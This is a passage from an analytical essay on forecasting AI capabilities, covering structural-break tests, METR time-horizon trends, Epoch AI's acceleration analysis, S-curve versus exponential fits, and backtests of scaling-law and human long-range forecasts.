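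Forecasts can break down even when the relationship between the predictor and the outcome hasn't changed. For example, a curve with too many parameters follows the noise in past data, so it fits that data well but forecasts badly. A real break in the relationship may also be too small to matter for forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to forecasts of American inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, and found evidence of a breakdown.

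In *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010), they turn to the comparison of two forecasting methods, such as a model and a baseline. A model that beats the baseline for five years and loses to it for the next five can look no better than the baseline on average, although its record has a clear pattern. Their fluctuation test instead calculates the difference in accuracy over every window of m consecutive forecasts:

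fluctuation = (sum of the differences in squared error over the window) ÷ (σ√m)

σ is the standard deviation of the differences, again allowing for correlation. The test compares the largest absolute value with a threshold that accounts for the number of windows searched, much as Andrews did for break dates. It would suit AI well, since a predictor such as training compute could easily be useful in one period and useless in the next. But it needs a long run of resolved forecasts from each method, and AI forecasting hasn't accumulated one.

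*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews the economic evidence and finds widespread instability in forecasts of output, inflation, exchange rates and asset prices. A predictor that works in one period often fails in another. Rossi concludes that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecast accuracy. She therefore recommends testing forecasting ability directly, and measuring it around each point in time instead of averaging it over the whole record.

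### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows that forecasters who believe growth has changed often do better to keep some data from before the change. The older data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also make it less noisy, and the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

The random walk with drift shows where the balance lies. Suppose growth changed by δ, and m₂ yearly changes have come in since. Using only those, the estimated growth rate has a squared error of K²/m₂ on average. Adding m₁ changes from before the break gives

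δ² × [m₁ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)]² + K² ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

The old data reduce the total error if

δ² < K²(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

With two years of new data and K at half a doubling, adding five years of old data helps if growth changed by less than 0.42 doublings a year, and adding one year helps if it changed by less than 0.61. The switch from seven-month to four-month doublings is a change of 1.29 doublings a year, so the forecaster should drop all the old data.

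The right-hand side of this condition is also the denominator of W, so old data start to do harm once the true change exceeds one standard error. A 5% test, however, requires an estimated change of about two standard errors when the date of the change is known and about three when it isn't. Someone who waits for a significant result before dropping the old data will therefore often wait too long. But acting on every estimated change above one standard error would often mean reacting to noise, so most of the remedies below are compromises.

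METR's January 2026 table shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the window's starting date. It covers three starting dates, on both the original and revised task sets. The intervals are METR's 95% ranges, which METR did not give for every window.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Five hours becomes, after two years (revised tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | about 66 hours |
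| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | about 240 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 1,500 hours |

The projections differ by a factor of almost five after one year and 23 after two. The table also shows that estimates from short windows are unstable. The revision shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in both shorter windows but did not change it in the longest one. This is partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the earliest points are identical in both versions.

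METR's range for the 131-day estimate, which covers models since 2023, excludes 196 days, but that doesn't by itself establish a break. The range reflects how the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. It doesn't include the chance that a few good years came from shocks rather than a higher growth rate, which a break test is meant to account for. Choosing 2023 or 2024 as the starting point after looking at the chart also raises Andrews's problem.

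One remedy is to average over windows, which avoids relying on a single break date. The three doubling times correspond to 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings a year. Their average is 2.92, and at that rate five hours becomes about 38 hours after a year. The average gives more weight to recent data because models released since 2024 appear in all three windows, while those from before 2023 appear in only one.

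Forecasters can also discount old data gradually by giving each yearly change λ times the weight of the next year's change. With a long history, the estimate is then as precise as a plain average of (1 + λ) ÷ (1 − λ) years, and n years after a break it still contains a fraction λⁿ of the initial bias. If λ is 0.7, the estimate is as precise as a 5.7-year average, and about half the bias remains after two years. If λ is 0.5, it is only as precise as a three-year average, but just a quarter of the bias remains after two years.

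A third approach is to combine forecasts from different models, often with equal weights. Averages have a good record in economics because the model that did best recently often does worse in the next period. Rossi's review treats combination as one of the main defences against instability. Averaging works best when the models err in different directions, which is less likely if their predictors have grown together.

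### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented candidate for a break in AI progress is a speed-up in the spring of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew by about 8 points a year before that April and about 15 points a year after, or 90% faster. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Ho and colleagues had found the same date in an earlier version of the scores. They fitted a line with a single bend, estimating the date of the bend and both slopes from the data. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95. Their threshold for declaring an acceleration was twice the old slope, so their method narrowly failed to detect this one. The ratio is also not a significance test, because it doesn't account for the search over dates or for the number of models on each side.

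The scores before the break deserve particular caution. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5, from March 2022, runs from 104 to 122, a width equal to more than two years of growth at the old average rate of 8 points a year. That growth was also uneven. The best score rose by about 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by 1.5 in the 13 months before GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The break therefore comes right after a slow period. If that slowness was due to chance, a break test will tend to exaggerate the change in growth.

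Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break against other explanations. It compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves included

- a single straight line
- a line with at most one bend, where the bend had to improve the fit by enough to justify the extra parameters
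- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for others, which allows both a jump and a change of slope
- smooth curves that accelerate, from a quadratic to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI then judged each curve by its forecasts. It fitted the curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's errors on later models, added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error on forecasts up to six months ahead. This method is much closer to what Giacomini and Rossi recommend than comparing how well the curves fit the whole record.

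On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, and reasoning models' scores then grew two to three times as fast as other models' scores. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

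This result relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 would have thought to include a separate line for reasoning models. The forecasts also reached at most a year ahead, so they can't show which curve to trust for 2030.

More recent scores help rule out some of the candidates. If reasoning models had brought only a one-off jump, growth should have returned to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models. Starting from o1's 142.7 in December 2024, the best score would have been about 151.5 in June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

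Scores on the same list show little sign that growth is still accelerating. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI describes growth over the whole period as linear, at 14 points a year. The ECI data therefore now support a change to a new, steady rate more than a smooth acceleration. METR found that progress has sped up again since October 2025, but it used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic published mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. There could therefore be a further break that the public scores don't yet show.

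### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues also simulated benchmark scores for models whose capabilities suddenly started growing two, four or eight times as fast, and checked how long their method took to detect the change. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months.

Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Increasing noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while fourfold accelerations were only slightly quicker to detect than twofold ones. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did.

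The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and length of the data. If a real acceleration has a 20% chance of occurring in a given period and the method never misses one, the probability that an alarm is genuine is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that established methods from time-series statistics might do better.

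Detecting a change within two or three months also seems optimistic for real data. The simulated trend is straight on either side of the break, whereas capabilities that follow a random walk would sometimes grow quickly for several months by chance. In the earlier example with permanent shocks, detecting a similar change took one to two years.

Missing a break causes large forecast errors at longer lead times. Ho and colleagues extend their single trend line, which rises 0.55 units a year, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, three years after they were writing. They convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks, since their conversion formula turns 4.4 units into roughly 1,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work.

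The interval assumes that one line describes the whole period. If growth instead continues at 0.689 a year, the estimated slope after April 2024, capability rises about 0.42 units more over the three years. Under the conversion formula, that makes the time horizon 4.7 times as long, about 80 weeks, which is far above the top of the interval. Both forecasts use the same scores and differ only in whether the line bends.

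### Exponential or S-curve?

The tests so far concern jumps from one growth rate to another. Growth could also be slowing gradually towards a ceiling, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's own data are compatible with this. The paper fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It places the curve's inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had concluded that this point lay far in the future.

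They also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability is what a model can do without reasoning, and reasoning is what training it to reason adds. Each follows its own S-curve, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Multiplying staggered S-curves can produce growth that looks exponential for years, because one technology takes off as another levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced curves, where growth starts exponential, weakens as each technology matures and stops after the last one. They argue that anyone who extrapolates the exponential is implicitly predicting further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning.

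The numerical support for the S-curve is weaker than it looks. Its mean squared error on the past data is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 30% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes on METR's original tasks, counts about a thousand times as much as a 30% error on the first GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes. The S-curve is therefore mostly a fit to the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they tested everything on the data they had fitted, and that their two-technology model has more parameters than METR's.

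The simple S-curve is symmetric, so it reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the original tasks, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 138 for GPT-5, from August. If the time horizon at the June inflection point was between the two, the ceiling would be roughly three to four and a half hours, or four to seven using METR's revised estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded both ranges, at around 12 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to the paper, includes a chart in which the next model is far above the curve, and compares the paper with years of official forecasts that repeatedly predicted solar power was about to level off.

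This is good evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but it is hardly evidence for or against the two-technology model, whose forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Distinguishing that model from the exponential requires measurements from after that date. METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian describe it, ended in May with Claude Mythos. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and Mythos was already beyond that. The conference version of Ge and colleagues' paper, *Position*, keeps the claim that growth isn't exponential but adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

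The dispute is hard to settle because an S-curve, like the earlier example with a 100-hour ceiling, falls behind an exponential too slowly for the gap to be clear given METR's wide intervals. The intervals are wide partly because there are too few suitable tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original set that are one to four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025.

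*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of trend directly to METR's task results: an exponential, two faster-than-exponential curves and a curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. The forecasts below are for the 50% time horizon, with 95% intervals for the date it reaches one month.

| Trend | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 |
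| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The three rising curves give dates less than a year apart for a one-month time horizon, but more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. These intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

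Equal fit is a weaker result than it sounds, because the comparison leaves out one result at a time and predicts it from the rest. A model's success on one task is easy to predict from its other tasks, whatever curve connects the model to earlier and later ones. A better test would leave out all the newest models and forecast their time horizons, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves.

Someone who appears to work at METR replied that adding earlier models might show which curve fits best, and guessed that it would be an exponential or a slightly faster power law over the whole period since 2019. The analyst added the older data and found that the curves still fit about equally well, but the data now had a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. Such a break in the trend could be distorting the comparison, since a smooth curve may bend upwards to fit it.

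The scale itself could also bend the trend, as it may have done between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend but note that this could happen again with longer tasks than the current ones. If very long tasks were unusually hard for their length, time horizons would level off even if models kept improving at the same rate.

If the data can't determine the curve, the forecaster needs outside knowledge or a default assumption. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law, under which a forecaster who doesn't understand a process should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. If the current trend began in 2019, the law gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of changing within two. But the trend's age should be counted from its last change, and if Epoch AI is right that it changed in April 2024, the current trend is only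 about two and a half years old. The chance of a change within two years is then 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 44%.

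## Backtests of benchmark and scaling extrapolations

Several quite different curves fit METR's task results about equally well, so a forecaster can't choose which one to extend by fit alone. A backtest is a more demanding test, in which the forecaster fits a method only to data up to some past date and scores its forecast against what happened next.

Most backtests in AI use small models' results to predict those of larger models built in the same way. Fewer use results up to a given date to predict those of later models, as a forecast of AI capability must.

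### How to run a fair backtest

To backtest an extrapolation, the forecaster picks a cut-off date and chooses the data, curve and benchmark using only what was available by then. A single cut-off may give a lucky result, so the forecaster repeats the test with later cut-offs, a method statisticians call a rolling origin. The forecaster should report errors separately for each lead time, next to the error of a baseline.

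*Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?* (2026) reports forecast error separately for each lead time from one to five days, using the same 169 starting dates for each. Its forecast had 1.2% less squared error than a random walk at one day and 15.5% less at five. A single average across lead times would have hidden that the forecast is of little use for the next day's price.

Comparing forecast errors across lead times can mislead if the test cases differ. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tests forecasts around a break, with 28 cases at one month, 20 at three and only 8 at six. The baseline's error falls from 1.21 at one month to 1.07 at six, probably because the longer forecasts were for dates when the transition was largely over.

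Overlapping forecasts can also make the average error look more precise than it is. Someone who makes a 12-month forecast every month for five years has 60 forecasts, but neighbouring ones share 11 of their 12 months, so a single surprise can affect a dozen errors. The data cover only about five separate years. If monthly shocks are independent, treating the 60 errors as independent makes the standard error of their average too small by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The carbon price study uses the Newey–West correction, which allows for correlation between the errors of nearby forecasts. The correction works poorly when the series is only a few times longer than the lead time, as it is for AI.

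Researchers can also bias a backtest by choosing benchmarks after the fact, because benchmarks still in use tend to be those on which models visibly improved. Benchmark designers add another bias when they select problems that the best current models get wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the creators of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam did this. Those models therefore score unusually low, and some of the later rise may come from the selection of problems rather than from better models. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Sarma and colleagues.

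Registering forecasts in advance prevents most of this. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a program issues and timestamps new forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity every day. The researchers fixed the analysis code beforehand, and they log missed days without filling them in later.

Revised data are harder to handle because they can change the measured growth rate. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the time horizons of seven AI systems on METR's original and revised tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship had a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so two models one doubling apart on the original tasks are about 1.2 doublings apart on the revised ones. A growth forecast based on the original tasks will therefore look too low on the revised ones, even if models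 improved as expected.

Ho and colleagues' combined capability scores have the same problem, because a result published in 2025 can change the score of a model from 2023. A strict backtest would re-estimate all the scores using only results available at the cut-off.

### From small models to large ones

The best-known success is now history. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. One was of its final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI fitted this curve:

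L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The models used for the fit were trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

The other forecast was of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Here OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute and fitted

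−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The GPT-4 Technical Report gives forecasts of the model's performance on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, that were registered before training finished. The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

The method extrapolates from small models' pass rates, so it needs problems that those models solve at least occasionally. It can't forecast abilities that small models lack entirely, which are often the ones people most want to know about. OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The task is to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

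OpenAI could also keep its training method the same across sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later evidence that a model's loss corresponds closely to its capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stay fixed. A company can keep the data fixed in its own experiments, but someone forecasting next year's best model has to allow for new data and training methods.

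Without such control, averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. If they were independent, averaging 23 tasks would reduce an 18-point error to about 4 points, less than the observed 6, so the tasks probably share some error.

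Benchmark scores are especially hard to forecast while they are near the bottom of their S-curve, because a model that scores 2% could be just below or far below the level where scores start to climb. Ho and colleagues also credit Owen's work for this point.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often individual tasks follow a smooth trend at all. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had related task performance y to loss x with the curve

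y = a·exp(cx) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for this curve to fit closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The results also depended on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with similar training data, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends looked quite different there. CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in the other, and the two studies gave models different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study were too similar to reveal one. On another task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data seemed to produce faster improvement.

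The 39% measures how well curves fit, not the share of forecasts that would succeed. A task with a close fit can still depart from its trend at a larger scale, and a noisy task may be predictable within a wide interval. But the figure shows that a forecaster should check a trend on the particular task and setup before extending it.

#### Curves with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to extrapolate irregular trends with a more flexible curve. On logarithmic axes it consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, it is

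y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error rate or another measure of performance, and x is the amount of compute, data or another input. The slope changes by c₁ around scale d, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. They fitted this curve and four simpler ones to results at smaller scales, then compared the curves' forecasts for larger scales. The curve with breaks was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no simpler curve was the most accurate on more than 14% of either group. On one test of recognising bird species from ten examples each, the curve with breaks had a typical error of about 2%, compared with 9% for an ordinary power law.

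Most of these tests included the bend in the data used for fitting. In the formula, if c₁ is 0.3 and f is 1, a bend already lowers the reducible part of y by about 3% at a tenth of the scale where the bend occurs. If f is 0.2, the reduction at that scale is less than one part in a million, far too small to measure. The curve can therefore extend a trend after a bend, or during a gradual one, but it can't predict a sharp bend that is still well ahead.

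#### Other predictors

Some methods forecast performance without using compute as a predictor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combines benchmark results into three general measures of ability and uses them to forecast how stronger models will do on other tasks. These forecasts were much more accurate than those based on training compute or model size. The paper also registered forecasts for models that did not exist yet, which is a stricter test than holding back existing models.

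More recent methods forecast a model's performance later in the same training run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend accuracy curves on 66 tasks. Its mean absolute error was 1.99%, a skill of 0.44 relative to logistic scaling laws, which had an error of 3.56%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated a proxy for performance on SuperGPQA, a question-answering benchmark, to a later point in training with a normalised error of 0.035. Both methods could help a company decide whether to continue a training run, but neither forecasts what its next training method will achieve.

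Many extrapolations also give a single number without a range, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. A backtest can measure the error of such forecasts but not their calibration.

### From older models to newer ones

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models to test six ways of predicting the best score on each of six benchmarks. Two methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. This measure was either PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's benchmark results, or an Elo rating, based on people's comparisons of two models' answers.

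They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared errors for the best models, in percentage points.

| General measure in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
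| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date had lower errors than those based on compute whenever they used an intermediate general measure. But few models were at the frontier, so small differences in the table may be luck. The lowest of six errors also tends to understate that method's future error. The table has no naive baseline, such as assuming the best score stays the same, so readers can't tell from the errors how much skill the methods had.

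Some of the test windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods, but they used the Elo method to forecast about a year ahead. For January 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, of 87% with carefully optimised agents and 54% with simple ones. The two forecasts differ because of the software around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions. In their data, the same version of Claude scored about 33% with a simple setup and 62% with the best public one. A difference in setup alone can therefore make a benchmark forecast wrong by about 30 points.

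Their forecasts of dates were much less certain. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. All their distributions had a longer tail toward later dates, which tends to happen when growth rates are uncertain.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves used many cut-offs but mainly scored the first six months. Ho and colleagues' September 2024 forecast, made from a single cut-off, extended further, to about a year.

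#### When the questions change but the model does not

Some of the error in a benchmark forecast arises even when the model stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and used each model's past scores to predict its score on newer questions. On average, older scores gave larger errors. In a separate analysis of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error for the next month more than doubled as the age of the score went from one month to twelve, and the largest errors grew fastest.

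The study included baselines and compared all the ages on the same target periods, which avoids the problem of comparing unequal sets of 28, 20 and 8 test cases. Using only the latest score, rather than averaging all past scores, reduced the mean absolute error by about a third in yearly data and a fifth in monthly data. In the monthly data, methods that modelled how the scores had changed over time did better still.

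Scores for the two GPT-5.6 models tested rose on newer questions about the news but fell on newer questions about scientific citations, so a forecaster can't correct for new questions by always subtracting a few points. The yearly comparisons use scores up to eight years old, but because the models stay fixed, they don't measure how well anyone can forecast AI progress eight years ahead.

### METR's trend, February 2025 to February 2026

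METR's time horizons allow one simple check at a lead time of almost a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a doubling time of 207 days, so the forecast is

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

Cotra reports that METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8, or 1.9 doublings. A forecast of no change would have been 3.6 doublings too low, so the forecast's skill against that baseline was about 0.47.

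METR's paper also gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, and an estimate of 143 days from 2024 models alone. The table shows how far each forecast falls short of METR's estimate and of the lower end of its interval.

| Assumption in February 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 | Doublings below 12 hours | Doublings below 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 3.6 | 2.4 |
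| Doubling every 240 days | 2.7 hours | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Doubling every 166 days | 4.2 hours | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5.3 hours | 1.2 | 0.0 |

If the true time horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval, the trend forecast was 0.7 doublings too low and measurement noise accounts for the other 1.2 doublings of the gap. Noise could therefore explain up to about 60% of the gap, which leaves nearly 40% as forecast error even in the case most favourable to the trend. The measurement could also have been too low. If the true horizon was 66 hours, the trend was 4.4 doublings too low. Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of the tasks longer than eight hours, which makes the bottom of the interval less plausible, so the trend was probably more than 0.7 doublings too low.

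An error of 0.7 doublings can occur without a structural break, since the illustrative shocks of half a doubling a year used earlier produce a typical one-year error of about half a doubling even if the growth rate stays constant. An error of 1.9 doublings would be much harder to explain that way, and the 2024 estimate suggests that faster growth had already begun. But AI Futures Project quotes METR's warning at the time that the speed-up was "difficult to distinguish from noise", so saying that forecasters should have used 143 days relies on hindsight.

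The check also breaks some of the rules for a fair backtest. The 207-day figure comes from a revised version of METR's paper that includes o3, which was released two months after the cut-off. Since o3 was above the trend, including it makes the forecast look slightly better. The growth rate comes from METR's original tasks, while the 60 minutes and the 12 hours come from the revised ones. Applying Costa's slope of 1.206 would raise the forecast to about 4 hours and narrow the gap by a third of a doubling.

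The target date matters even more. If the check had ended in late January 2026, the forecast would have been 3.1 hours, compared with about five hours for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5. The gap would have been only 0.7 doublings, with the forecast inside METR's interval for that model. The best measured time horizon jumps when a new model appears, so a forecast can look good or bad depending on whether the check falls just before or just after a release. A rolling backtest would average over many dates.

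### Lead times that backtests have reached

Training loss extrapolates best, provided the training method stays the same. Averages over many tasks extrapolate reasonably well across a tenfold increase in compute, but single tasks are much less reliable. None of these forecasts looked far ahead in calendar time. Pimpale and colleagues cite a doubling time of nine months for the compute used in large training runs. At that rate, the 1,000-fold increase in compute that OpenAI extrapolated across would take seven and a half years, but OpenAI made its forecast at most the length of one training run ahead.

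The evidence on forecasts of the best models' performance is strongest for two to six months ahead, where errors of around 10 percentage points on a benchmark are normal. At about a year ahead, Ho and colleagues' forecast and the METR check both predicted substantial progress but underestimated it. These two results aren't independent, because the periods they cover overlap by about half and reasoning models spread during both.

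These backtests provide almost no evidence about forecasts of frontier capability more than a year ahead. METR found that the growth rate since 2023, estimated without its shortest tasks, roughly matches the growth rate since 2019. But METR made this comparison after the results were known, so it can't show whether someone in 2019 would have predicted the later growth.

More analysis of the same data would not help much. If a forecaster needs two years of data to fit a trend, the seven years of time horizons allow five separate one-year forecasts, two two-year forecasts and one five-year forecast. All of them would rely on tasks that METR chose after most of the progress had happened. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, so the first five-year forecasts of it registered in advance cannot be checked until 2030.

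## How forecasts by people and language models turned out

People have forecast technology and politics for much longer than METR has measured time horizons, and their record might show how fast accuracy falls as lead time grows.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a record of how long-range forecasts had turned out and found little he could use. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but sources differ on what counts as a city, and none had figures for exactly that year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone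 involved in the most prominent forecasting exercises had later checked the results.

Even a long list of correct forecasts may not show skill, because some forecasts are easy. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that experts' long-term technology forecasts had done worse than random guessing, while Kott and Perconti concluded in 2018 that experts' forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had been quite accurate. Muehlhauser thinks both studies have many of the problems above, and he doesn't find Fye and colleagues' model of random guessing convincing. It is hard to say how often a random guess that a technology will be in use by 2000 should turn out right.

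The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by giving experts fixed answers to choose from, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Some of his questions had lead times of up to 25 years, but the results he published in 2005 mostly compare forecasts made one or two years ahead with forecasts made three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that expert accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, although people sometimes cite the results as evidence that it falls to chance within five years. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly used lead times of one to six months.

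### Long questions may be easier questions

Comparing forecasts at different lead times usually means comparing different questions. Suppose forecasts of whether a close vote in parliament will pass have a Brier score of 0.25 a month ahead and 0.16 a day ahead. Forecasts of whether a country will still be a monarchy on a given date score 0.04 three years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. On both questions, forecasts improve as the date approaches. But pooling the two questions gives an average score of 0.025 for lead times of a year or more and 0.205 for lead times of a month or less, which makes forecasts seem to get better with longer lead times.

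niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, looked for this effect in about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two websites where mostly hobbyists forecast events. Lead times ran from a day to ten years. In the pooled forecasts, the correlation between lead time and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, which is practically zero. niplav then compared whole questions, and those that ran for longer had slightly better scores, though on Metaculus the difference was well within what chance would produce. Only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question did a pattern appear on both sites: the later forecasts were generally more accurate.

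Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question keeps the subject fixed, so differences in difficulty between questions can't hide the effect of lead time. But the comparison partly measures how much of the answer is already known when each forecast is made. Someone who forecasts a year's rainfall in December, for example, already knows how much fell in the first eleven months. Also, a question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" ends early if the answer is yes, so a forecast's lead time isn't known until the question ends. And only questions that run for at least five years have five-year forecasts, so the comparison can't show how well people would have forecast other subjects that far ahead.

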